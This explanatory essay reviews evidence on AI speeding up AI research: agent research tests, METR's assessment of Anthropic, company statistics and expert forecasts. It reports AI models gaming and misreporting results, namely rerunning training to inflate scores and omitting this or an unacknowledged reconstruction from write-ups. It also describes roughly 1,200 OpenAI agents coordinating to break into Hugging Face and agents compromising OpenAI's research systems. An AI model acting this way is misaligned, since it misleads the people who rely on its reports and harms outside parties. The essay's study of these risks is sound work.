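Both models overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. If a method has no effect and its score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. The models' transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up left its reruns out. Both write-ups also presented their methods as newer than they were.

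A person would have to check every result from such a researcher. In Burtsev's formula, this checking lowers the share of each gain that carries over to the next system, and it could cancel much of the benefit of having more AI researchers.

Newer models came out before Epoch AI finished its write-up. They had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so their test was closer to repeating a known method than inventing one. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial reconstruction of SDPO, which it didn't acknowledge. Fable 5.1 tried to reconstruct the method but gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 still fell short of the published result when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas remains a bottleneck, as does coming up with them.

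The test sets a high bar because it compares the models with a published success rather than a typical attempt. A good human team with the same 3,000 hours might also fail. Kirgis and colleagues also report that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities at frontier AI research, so its score may understate what Anthropic's own staff can do with the technology. Fable 5 still led the two speed contests, which suggests that it was more than good enough at engineering to attempt Epoch AI's task.

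### Two unpublished questions

Kirgis and colleagues removed the score. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked authors of those papers to grade the results as submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how the "personas" a language model can adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for analysing tables have drifted beyond what it can handle. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, extra money for AI chips, and full internet access.

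| Criterion | Personas paper | Tables paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the runs, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The graders found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ideas.

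The agents ran into trouble when those hypotheses failed. The personas agent had set aside 42 hours to explore but settled on a method after five. The tables agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours, based on small tests on artificial data. Instead of looking for more, it wrote a paper arguing that the model's internal signals were of no use for the task. Viet Nguyen, one of the graders, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

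AI reviewers read the drafts and gave the agents plenty of warning. One reviewer, a copy of the agent's own model that saw only the finished paper, found many of the faults that the human graders later found, and never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. David Africa, the other grader, observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the personas agent discarded them.

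Unreliable reviewing can't easily explain scores of 1 and 2 out of 6. They are too low to be borderline cases that went the wrong way, and the graders had spent months on the questions. But conference reviewing is unreliable enough that an occasional acceptance is weak evidence of ability, especially since developers can submit many AI-written papers and publicize the one that is accepted. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

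A better setup might have helped, and that is harder to rule out. *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC, a test of reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with no change to the model. Testers had let it keep its private reasoning from one move to the next and summarized older moves instead of deleting them. Kirgis and colleagues therefore repeated the tables question with Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. This agent improved on the earlier attempt by finding a real data set to work with, but it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days and again contributed nothing new.

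Sol behaved more honestly in this test than in Epoch AI's. It registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding, whereas in Epoch AI's test it inflated a score. One possible reason is that Epoch AI gave it a number to raise and Kirgis and colleagues did not, though the software and instructions also differed. If that is the reason, it counts against trying to automate research by giving agents better targets, because targets that are easy to make progress on are also easy to cheat on.

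Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and the agents had to submit something even if they had nothing to report. Some of the core team had already argued publicly that runaway superintelligence is unlikely to be imminent. The team discloses this and published the reviews and much of the agents' work so that others can judge. Its collaborators disagree about what went wrong. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others think the agents became locked into an early belief. The second explanation fits better with the Unique Games proof, because its new construction is evidence against a general lack of creativity in AI.

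### Can many agents replace good judgement?

If a single agent gives up too early, a company could run ten thousand of them and keep the best result. In *AI Colonies Are Coming* (2026), the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa argues more generally that the frontier of AI is now what a colony of models can do together. Many people credit a large swarm of agents with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem.

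Naam thinks swarms of agents mostly add speed. A thousand agents can solve a thousand separate problems at once, but in the experiments he reviews, the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly as agents are added and may stop. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion assume much larger gains. He accepts that there is less data than he would like and that better ways of dividing up the work could change these results.

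Simple probability shows why a swarm helps much more with some problems than with others. The table gives the chance that at least one agent succeeds if all work independently.

| Chance that one agent succeeds | With 1,000 agents | With 1,000,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

Running many copies of a model makes a rare success nearly certain, but it helps little with a problem far beyond the model's ability. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so the real chances are lower than these. If every copy drops the ambitious hypothesis on the first day, running a million copies won't get it tested.

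Someone or something also has to identify the successful attempts. With a proof checker, one correct proof among ten thousand attempts is enough. Suppose instead that ten thousand agents each write a research paper, that one paper in a thousand is good, and that a reviewer approves every good paper but also 1% of the bad ones. The reviewer then approves ten good papers and about a hundred bad ones. If the reviewer approves only one in ten thousand bad papers, about one bad paper gets through with the ten good ones. The value of running many agents therefore depends heavily on the reviewer's accuracy, which adding agents doesn't improve.

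AI might also supply the judgement. Kirgis and colleagues note that their AI reviewers were better at rejecting weak papers than the agents were at writing strong ones. A reliable AI reviewer could select the best papers from a swarm's output, and developers could use its verdicts to train better researchers. But both of the agents' papers deserved rejection, so the result doesn't show whether the reviewers recognized quality or would have rejected any paper. Researchers could test this by mixing the AI papers with good human ones and checking whether the reviewers separate them.

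Agents can also divide up a job instead of all attempting the same thing, evidently even when nobody planned for them to. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete security tests separately. Instead, they set up a makeshift message board, coordinated with one another and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. But each agent could tell whether a break-in had worked, which is much easier than judging whether a research direction is promising.

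### A growing chasm

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable results and on open-ended ones. One reason to expect such a gap is that models get far more practice in training on tasks where a computer can check their answers. Kapoor and Narayanan also helped lead the test of the two unpublished questions, so the essay and that test are not independent evidence.

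Epoch AI found a similar weakness in ordinary office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from their own organization, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to people. The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the successors to both models, tested in November, didn't meet the standard for an employee either.

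The usual reply is that gaps like this have closed before, and some have closed since the July tests. Kirgis and colleagues cited as support a complex board game at which leading models had failed to improve, even after 30 attempts with notes on what they had learned. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also presented the game in July as a sign that AI struggles to learn from experience. By late November, three newer models were improving substantially over ten games. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* no longer finds much of a gap between AI and humans. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling at the video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty.

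Games have clear rules and a winner, so these cases don't show that AI is catching up at choosing research questions. Freelance work is more open-ended, because a client has to accept the finished project. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports that the best success rate on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from freelance projects, rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. If the rate grew by the same factor again, it would reach 100% in about nine more months, although the remaining projects are presumably harder.

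Another test that Clark describes comes closer to scientific judgement. An agent has to work out how a material conducts heat, using a simulator and a few experiments of its own design. It isn't told that the simulator may leave out some of the physics. To succeed, it has to doubt what it was given, and Kirgis and colleagues consider failure to do so a well-known weakness of language models. Only GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 did this reliably at their default settings when the simulator was wrong. Both are newer than the models that failed on the two unpublished questions. The testers still know the right answer to the heat problem, but the agent can't see it while it works.

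The chasm between AI's ability on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones can keep growing while AI improves at both, if it improves faster at the checkable ones. For takeoff, the size of the chasm matters less than whether AI is good enough at open-ended tasks to run research without people. AI is getting better at open-ended tasks, but the only direct tests of this ability on AI research used models from mid-2026. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat theirs with stronger models.

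AI research may also need less open-ended work than a conference paper does. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the progress at leading companies comes from new ideas and how much from steadily raising well-defined scores. People still choose the research directions at Anthropic, yet METR estimates that progress there has roughly doubled in speed (discussed in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). By Tadepalli's formula, this kind of acceleration could go much further if choosing directions and judging results make up only a small share of research.

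## Measurements inside AI companies

METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed, based on eleven weeks of work inside the company. AI does much of the development work there, so METR could look for the feedback loop directly instead of estimating it from the history of other technologies. Anthropic and OpenAI also publish their own figures, but most of these measure how much work AI does, which is a poor guide to how fast the models improve.

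### METR's assessment of Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic between mid-August and late October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. METR saw performance data for unreleased models but didn't have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

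In conclusions published on November 5, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and said that a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. AP (2026) summarized the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's claim is narrower because it covers only well-specified tasks, on which AI has advanced furthest.

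The public part of the case relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, explains that the index uses item response theory, a statistical technique that places models and benchmarks on one scale. In a standard form of the theory, a model's chance of getting a question right is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

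Here *s* is how sharply a benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If *s* is 1, a model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty succeeds half the time, one 2 points better succeeds 88% of the time, and one 4 points better succeeds 98%. A single benchmark becomes uninformative as scores approach 100%, but harder ones can replace it, and no model has to be tested on every benchmark. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

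To look for acceleration, analysts fit one straight line to the scores before some date and another to the scores after it, then divide the second slope by the first. For example, the ratio would be 1.9 if the index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year afterwards. METR estimates a ratio of 1.9 for Anthropic's models, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, which means they improved nearly twice as fast after that date as before it.

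Other versions of the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low, which would exaggerate the rise since then, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

According to Lorica, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though it thinks other factors probably mattered in late 2025. If the pace of progress doubled, for example, an 80% share would mean that AI alone raised it to about 1.8 times its earlier level. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

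Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can examine the argument from benchmark scores, but they have to trust METR about the 80% and about bottlenecks, because Anthropic also redacted the bottleneck analysis, as Mowshowitz points out.

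### What the companies report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, is mainly about engineering. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the newest model, as without AI. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and it expects the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold.

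Anthropic also tests how well Claude does parts of the research itself. It gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude made the code about 3 times as fast, and by April 2026 about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. In the weak-to-strong experiment, Claude's agents closed 97% of the gap, while two researchers closed 23% in about a week. But the agents' method didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models, which is the problem Whitfill and Wu identified with research on small models.

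To test models' judgement, Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour and asked various models what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred the model's next step to the researcher's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for Mythos Preview. The rise is informative, but because Anthropic chose moments when researchers had done badly, a model could win most of these comparisons and still have worse judgement than the same researchers usually do.

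In September 2026 Anthropic tried to measure how much of its research is done by AI. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this measure alongside measures of how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) explains the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records and internal messages and sorted them into a hierarchy whose lowest level has 378 types of task. Claude investigated how staff did each type, and a separate copy of Claude rated AI's part in it on a scale from none to complete autonomy.

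By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), also from September, mostly measures how much its researchers use AI agents. Before June, agents ran for less total time than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at public prices. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

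People at OpenAI still choose the priorities, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. In more than half of the cases where agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, somebody had to step in at least once. Researchers who ran experiments were each running more than at any time since January 2025, but OpenAI's compute had also grown. OpenAI doesn't estimate how much faster its models are improving, and it expects overall progress to speed up by less than these figures.

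### From more code to faster progress

AI can write most of a company's code without staff producing much more or models improving much faster. Suppose a team needs 1,000 lines of code a week and AI starts writing 800 of them. AI's share is 80%, but the team produces as much code as before and gains only the time it saves. If people instead keep writing 1,000 lines and AI adds 4,000, AI's share is again 80%, but the team now produces five times as much code. Even then, the extra code may not be worth much, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very low value. In October 2025, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, guessed that engineers at a company where AI writes 90% of the code would be less than twice as productive.

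Staff output also depends on the work AI doesn't speed up. Suppose AI makes 80% of research work ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. A project that took 100 hours now takes 28, with 8 hours for the work AI speeds up and 20 for the rest, so it is about 3.6 times faster. The work AI doesn't speed up grows from 20% of the project's time to 71%. If AI became ten times faster again, the project would be 4.8 times faster than at the start, and further gains in AI speed could never make it more than 5 times faster. Extending AI's help from 80% to 90% of the work, at the original tenfold speed, would do more, making the project 5.3 times faster.

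By the same arithmetic, if Anthropic's 26% is a share of working time and the work Claude leads took no human time at all, research would go only 1.35 times faster. Most of a larger gain would have to come from the work that people and Claude do together.

These examples assume that every project needs the same mix of work as before. In practice, researchers will write more code when code is cheap. Thomas Kwa of METR allows for this when he estimates what Anthropic's eightfold increase in code implies (Kwa (2026) stresses that others at METR disagree with him). In his simplest model:

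gain in researcher output = (gain in code)^(share of time spent coding before AI)

If researchers used to spend half their time coding, producing eight times as much code makes them √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. This estimate hardly changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other work. Researchers might now code 23 times faster and spend 17% of their time on it, or code 4.8 times faster and spend 83% of their time on it. Either way, they produce eight times as much code and are between 2.7 and 3 times as productive overall.

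Kwa then considers why the real gain could be lower. In a METR trial in early 2025, programmers who could use AI wrote about 1.8 times as many lines of code per task as those who couldn't. If the same is true at Anthropic, the eightfold increase is equivalent to about a 4.4-fold one, and researchers are about twice as productive. People also use AI to write things they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, such as a diagram of every dependency in a project. His central estimate is a gain of about 2.5 times. Staff surveys are no more reliable, because the programmers in the METR trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In a May review, METR (2026) criticized the sample size, framing and questions of an earlier Anthropic staff survey and considered it weak evidence.

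AI progress depends on compute as well as researchers, so making researchers faster speeds it up by a smaller factor. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which the speed of research is proportional to (speed of researchers)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45. With compute unchanged, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive make research about 1.8 times as fast. By this estimate, an eightfold increase in code less than doubles the speed of research, even before discounting wordy or useless code.

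In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's result. She works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Models improve because companies train them with more compute and researchers find more efficient methods. If each normally contributes half of the progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to arrive three times as fast for overall progress to become twice as fast. If better methods normally contribute two-thirds, they have to arrive 2.5 times as fast.

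Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, researchers have to work nine times as fast to find better methods three times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about how much AI contributed, Cotra estimates that AI had to make researchers four to nine times as fast to double progress at first. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she thinks it might take a tenfold gain to sustain the doubled pace today. Anthropic staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain from internal models, which is close to her figure but is another self-report.

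Anthropic used a much more pessimistic conversion earlier in the year. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes the company as estimating that doubling progress would take about ten times the gain it had observed. The table compares the estimates.

| Estimate | How much faster researchers must work to double progress |
|---|---|
| Greenblatt's formula, as Kwa applies it | 3.5 times |
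| Redwood Research | about 5 times |
| Cotra | 4 to 9 times at first, perhaps 10 times now |
| Anthropic, as Redwood Research interprets it | about 40 times |

If progress rises as a fixed power of researchers' speed, staff who work four times as fast make progress 2.1 times as fast on the first estimate and only 1.3 times as fast on the last. The estimates disagree about how to convert researchers' speed into progress, which better surveys of staff can't settle. METR avoids the problem by measuring the models themselves. If METR is right that progress has doubled mainly because of AI, then Anthropic's conversion was probably too pessimistic, because it would require researchers to work 40 times as fast, and nobody reports that they do.

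### One doubling or the start of a loop

A doubled pace doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself. In a pile of uranium with a *k* of 0.5, each neutron from an outside source leads to half a neutron in the next generation, a quarter in the one after that, and so on. Including the original neutron, the total is 1/(1 − *k*), or two neutrons for each one the source supplies, but the reaction dies out without the source. If human researchers are the source and AI multiplies their work in the same way, a loop half as strong as it needs to be could produce the doubling METR found. A loop 90% as strong as it needs to be could make progress ten times as fast and still depend on people.

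AI progress has nearly doubled in speed before, for other reasons. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The change roughly coincided with reasoning models and more use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Matheus Popst argues that the acceleration came at least 18 months before AI coding tools could have helped researchers much. He suspects it is temporary, because companies were expanding expensive new methods from a very low starting level. METR's comparison period begins in March 2024, so the new doubling comes on top of most of the earlier acceleration.

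Data from unreleased models make a single jump less likely this time. Mowshowitz writes that someone who looks only at public models can argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace. The scores of newer internal models don't fit that pattern, and adding them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

Cotra's point about easy ideas running out is also evidence against a one-off gain. If AI had made researchers faster once and then stopped helping more, they would have used up the easy discoveries sooner, and progress would have drifted back toward its old rate. AI's help has to keep growing to hold the doubled pace. Explosive growth has a stronger requirement, that AI's help grow faster than the problems get harder. However, a year is a short time in which to notice progress drifting back.

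Repeating the measurement is the most direct way to find out more. If METR finds next year that models are improving four times as fast as in the original period, with the same proportional error as now, its interval would run from about 3.2 to 5.9, entirely above today's interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the true pace rises only to 2.5 times the original, the interval would run from about 2.0 to 3.7 and overlap with today's. METR could therefore recognize a fast-accelerating loop within a year, but might need several years to distinguish a slowly accelerating one from a steady pace.

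A measurement would also have to separate the effect of the self-improvement loop from the effect of companies' spending. Kwa says compute is tripling every year, which in Greenblatt's formula makes research about 1.6 times as fast each year without any help from AI. A self-sustaining loop would keep accelerating even with a fixed number of chips and people. To estimate the loop's strength, Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending among staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes further measures because benchmark scores may not reflect how much of the work AI has taken over.

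The cleanest test would be to take AI away from randomly chosen researchers and see how much they slow down. Kwa reports that METR tried to run such a trial with programmers but couldn't, because the programmers were too unwilling to work without AI. A company could instead compare teams that have the newest model with teams that have the previous one. If the advantage of having the newer model grew faster than the difficulty of the problems with each generation, that would be much better evidence of a self-sustaining loop than another increase in lines of code.

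OpenAI came close to running such a test by accident. On July 20, after finding that agents had compromised its research systems, it shut down a service used for training and restored it with tighter restrictions. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. In August it added security rules for its Astra model, and over the following week the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. People can evidently still interrupt the most advanced part of the loop, though much of the computing power then goes to other research. OpenAI's figures measure chip use and don't show whether its models improved more slowly in those weeks.

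### Anthropic's threshold and the critics

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress. According to Cotra's account of the July 2026 version, the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI could plausibly be the cause.

Anthropic's public risk report from August acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but said that the pace had not yet doubled. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just below 2x. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above 2x. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97x from one indicator in the private report. METR's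 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

In early November, Anthropic said in the documents for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said that it had met the threshold. Anthropic said it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. The statement is therefore a forecast by the company with the most data, not a second measurement that confirms METR's. Four days before the amended filing, Cotra had concluded from METR's report that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

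Anthropic's shares began trading nine days after the amended filing. Investors value a company more if its product speeds up its own development, so Anthropic had a reason to make the acceleration look large. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message* had already asked whether the June report was marketing hype. But Anthropic's public statement in August made the acceleration sound smaller than its private estimate did, whereas a company trying to impress investors would be expected to make it sound larger. METR had no shares to sell, and according to Mowshowitz, its team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration.

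The missing data are a more serious problem. Anthropic chose what to redact, and METR needs the company's cooperation to do this kind of work. Even if both acted in good faith, other researchers can't test whether the redacted evidence supports METR's conclusion or one of the other interpretations METR considered plausible. The assessment also covers only one company, and the ratio for all developers is lower, at 1.4, so the rest of the field may not have sped up as much. Mowshowitz writes that many forecasters still moved their dates earlier after reading the assessment.

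## What researchers and forecasters expect

Expert opinion can draw on evidence missing from published measurements. People who build AI see unreleased models and failed experiments, and experienced forecasters know how often bold predictions fail. But experts read the same reports and listen to one another, so a dozen similar forecasts may depend on one piece of evidence.

### Twenty-five AI researchers

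Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people for a study published in March 2026. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Twenty considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

The interviewees disagreed about how hard the remaining steps are. Most researchers at the leading companies saw a fairly clear path of gradual improvements, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would require new ideas. In 16 of the interviews, people gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Eleven brought up compute as a possible limit and five brought up data.

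Both groups had explanations for the split. A researcher who had left one of the leading companies said that people inside them had watched years of arguments against fast progress turn out false. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, where someone who talks about an intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". People who believe in fast progress also tend to leave universities for AI companies, which have investors to impress. First-hand experience of rapid progress is stronger evidence about the recent pace than about whether the last steps will resemble the earlier ones.

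Fifteen of the researchers distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder to automate. A PhD student argued that most ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical. Two others thought AI could already produce plenty of ideas and that the hard part was telling the good ones from the bad.

Some of the milestones they proposed can now be checked. A professor said that a model able to write 10,000 lines of correct code would be a key milestone, and AI has since translated a program about fifty times that long. A company researcher was waiting for a time horizon of 40 hours, which they thought was about five doublings away. At four months per doubling, that would come in the spring of 2027. The PhD student wanted to see AI propose a new approach to the later stages of training and show that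 it works on a large model. Epoch AI's hidden-method test asked for something similar, and the models fell well short. So far, AI has improved faster at coding than at coming up with research ideas, as the researchers expected.

The sample can't show how common these views are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 25 (14%) took part. They found ten of the 25 through personal contacts and recommendations, and seven through their writing on self-improvement or related work. People who don't take the subject seriously were probably less likely to spend an hour discussing it.

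### Later dates for a broader milestone

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute polled experts and superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. It asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, according to the institute's June report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

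This milestone is much broader than automating AI research. It also covers law, teaching and management, so its date depends on the occupation that is hardest to automate. A panellist could expect AI to do all AI research by 2032 and still answer 2050 for this milestone.

However, a panellist who expects a fast takeoff soon after that point shouldn't leave an 18-year gap, because superintelligence could do the other jobs too. The late dates therefore suggest that the typical panellist either expects AI research to be automated much later than the AI companies do, or doubts that automating it would lead to an explosion. The poll doesn't distinguish between these two views, and it took place about six months before METR's assessment.

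Small changes in the question can affect forecasts more than the choice of experts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main forecasts for the research organization RAND. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers led by Grace, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Slow adoption by employers might explain part of this gap, but 69 years seems too long for it to explain the whole. The two dates were also 13 and 48 years earlier, respectively, than in a survey the year before. Answers this unstable are weak evidence about whether the last stage of AI progress will take two years or twenty.

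### The September warning

On September 28, 2026, Axios published *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026), about a warning from prominent AI researchers. Olson doesn't give the title of their paper, but it is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* It has the same authors and ends with the sentence Olson quotes, which says that once an explosion begins, "the window for action may close". Olson writes that self-improving AI "will create" an explosion, whereas Chan and colleagues write that it could. Olson does add that they consider this far from certain.

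The paper has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, who all won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-founder of Anthropic are also authors.

They argue that AI does a growing share of the work of building its successor, so each advance speeds up more of the next one. Once AI does all of that work, even today's efficiency gains would make the AI workforce a hundred times as large within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. They then consider what might stop the process.

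| Obstacle | What Chan and colleagues conclude |
|---|---|
| Ideas get harder to find | Probably doesn't prevent an explosion, though the data are limited |
| Experiments need scarce compute | The evidence is mixed |
| Training data run short | Matters less for AI research, where agents can test their own changes, than for fields like biology |
| Some tasks resist automation | Needn't prevent an explosion if automation is fast enough, on indirect evidence |
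| Training runs take months | Nobody has direct evidence |

In the paper's projection, AI progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation, so that a year's progress at today's pace would take five weeks. This assumes that none of the other obstacles slows progress and that r, the returns to research, stays at the central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI. The 90% ranges for those estimates are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Two of these ranges include values below 1, at which the feedback loop would fade. According to the paper, growing compute may have inflated the estimates, and leaving out the later stages of training may have lowered them.

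The warning adds little new data. Eth and Davidson are among its authors, and its estimates of r come from earlier work on the history of AI software. It is useful as evidence mainly because it shows that people who can see inside OpenAI and Anthropic take the possibility of an explosion seriously enough to sign. But it gives no probability, and someone who puts the chance at 15% could sign it as honestly as someone who puts it at 90%, since both would want governments to prepare. It calls for mandatory reporting on how much of their AI research companies have automated, and for ways to slow the process down.

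### Forecasts after METR's assessment

The sharpest change of view came from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, which had already revised its forecasts several times. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalls that when the group published the scenario in April 2025, nearly all its authors considered 2027 one of the most likely years for takeoff. By December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, in large part because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

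The forecasts then moved earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, had moved his median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the group wrote that its forecasts had hardly changed.

Five days after METR published its assessment, the group changed its forecasts a great deal. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. This is close to the third of the five stages, where AI does all AI research. In August, Kokotajlo, the group's most aggressive forecaster, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November, all the group's forecasters thought it would probably arrive during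 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

They name METR's assessment as the biggest reason, which they read as meaning that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, their own model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. They then tried several ways of re-estimating the date.

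| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent pace with no further acceleration | July to September 2027 |
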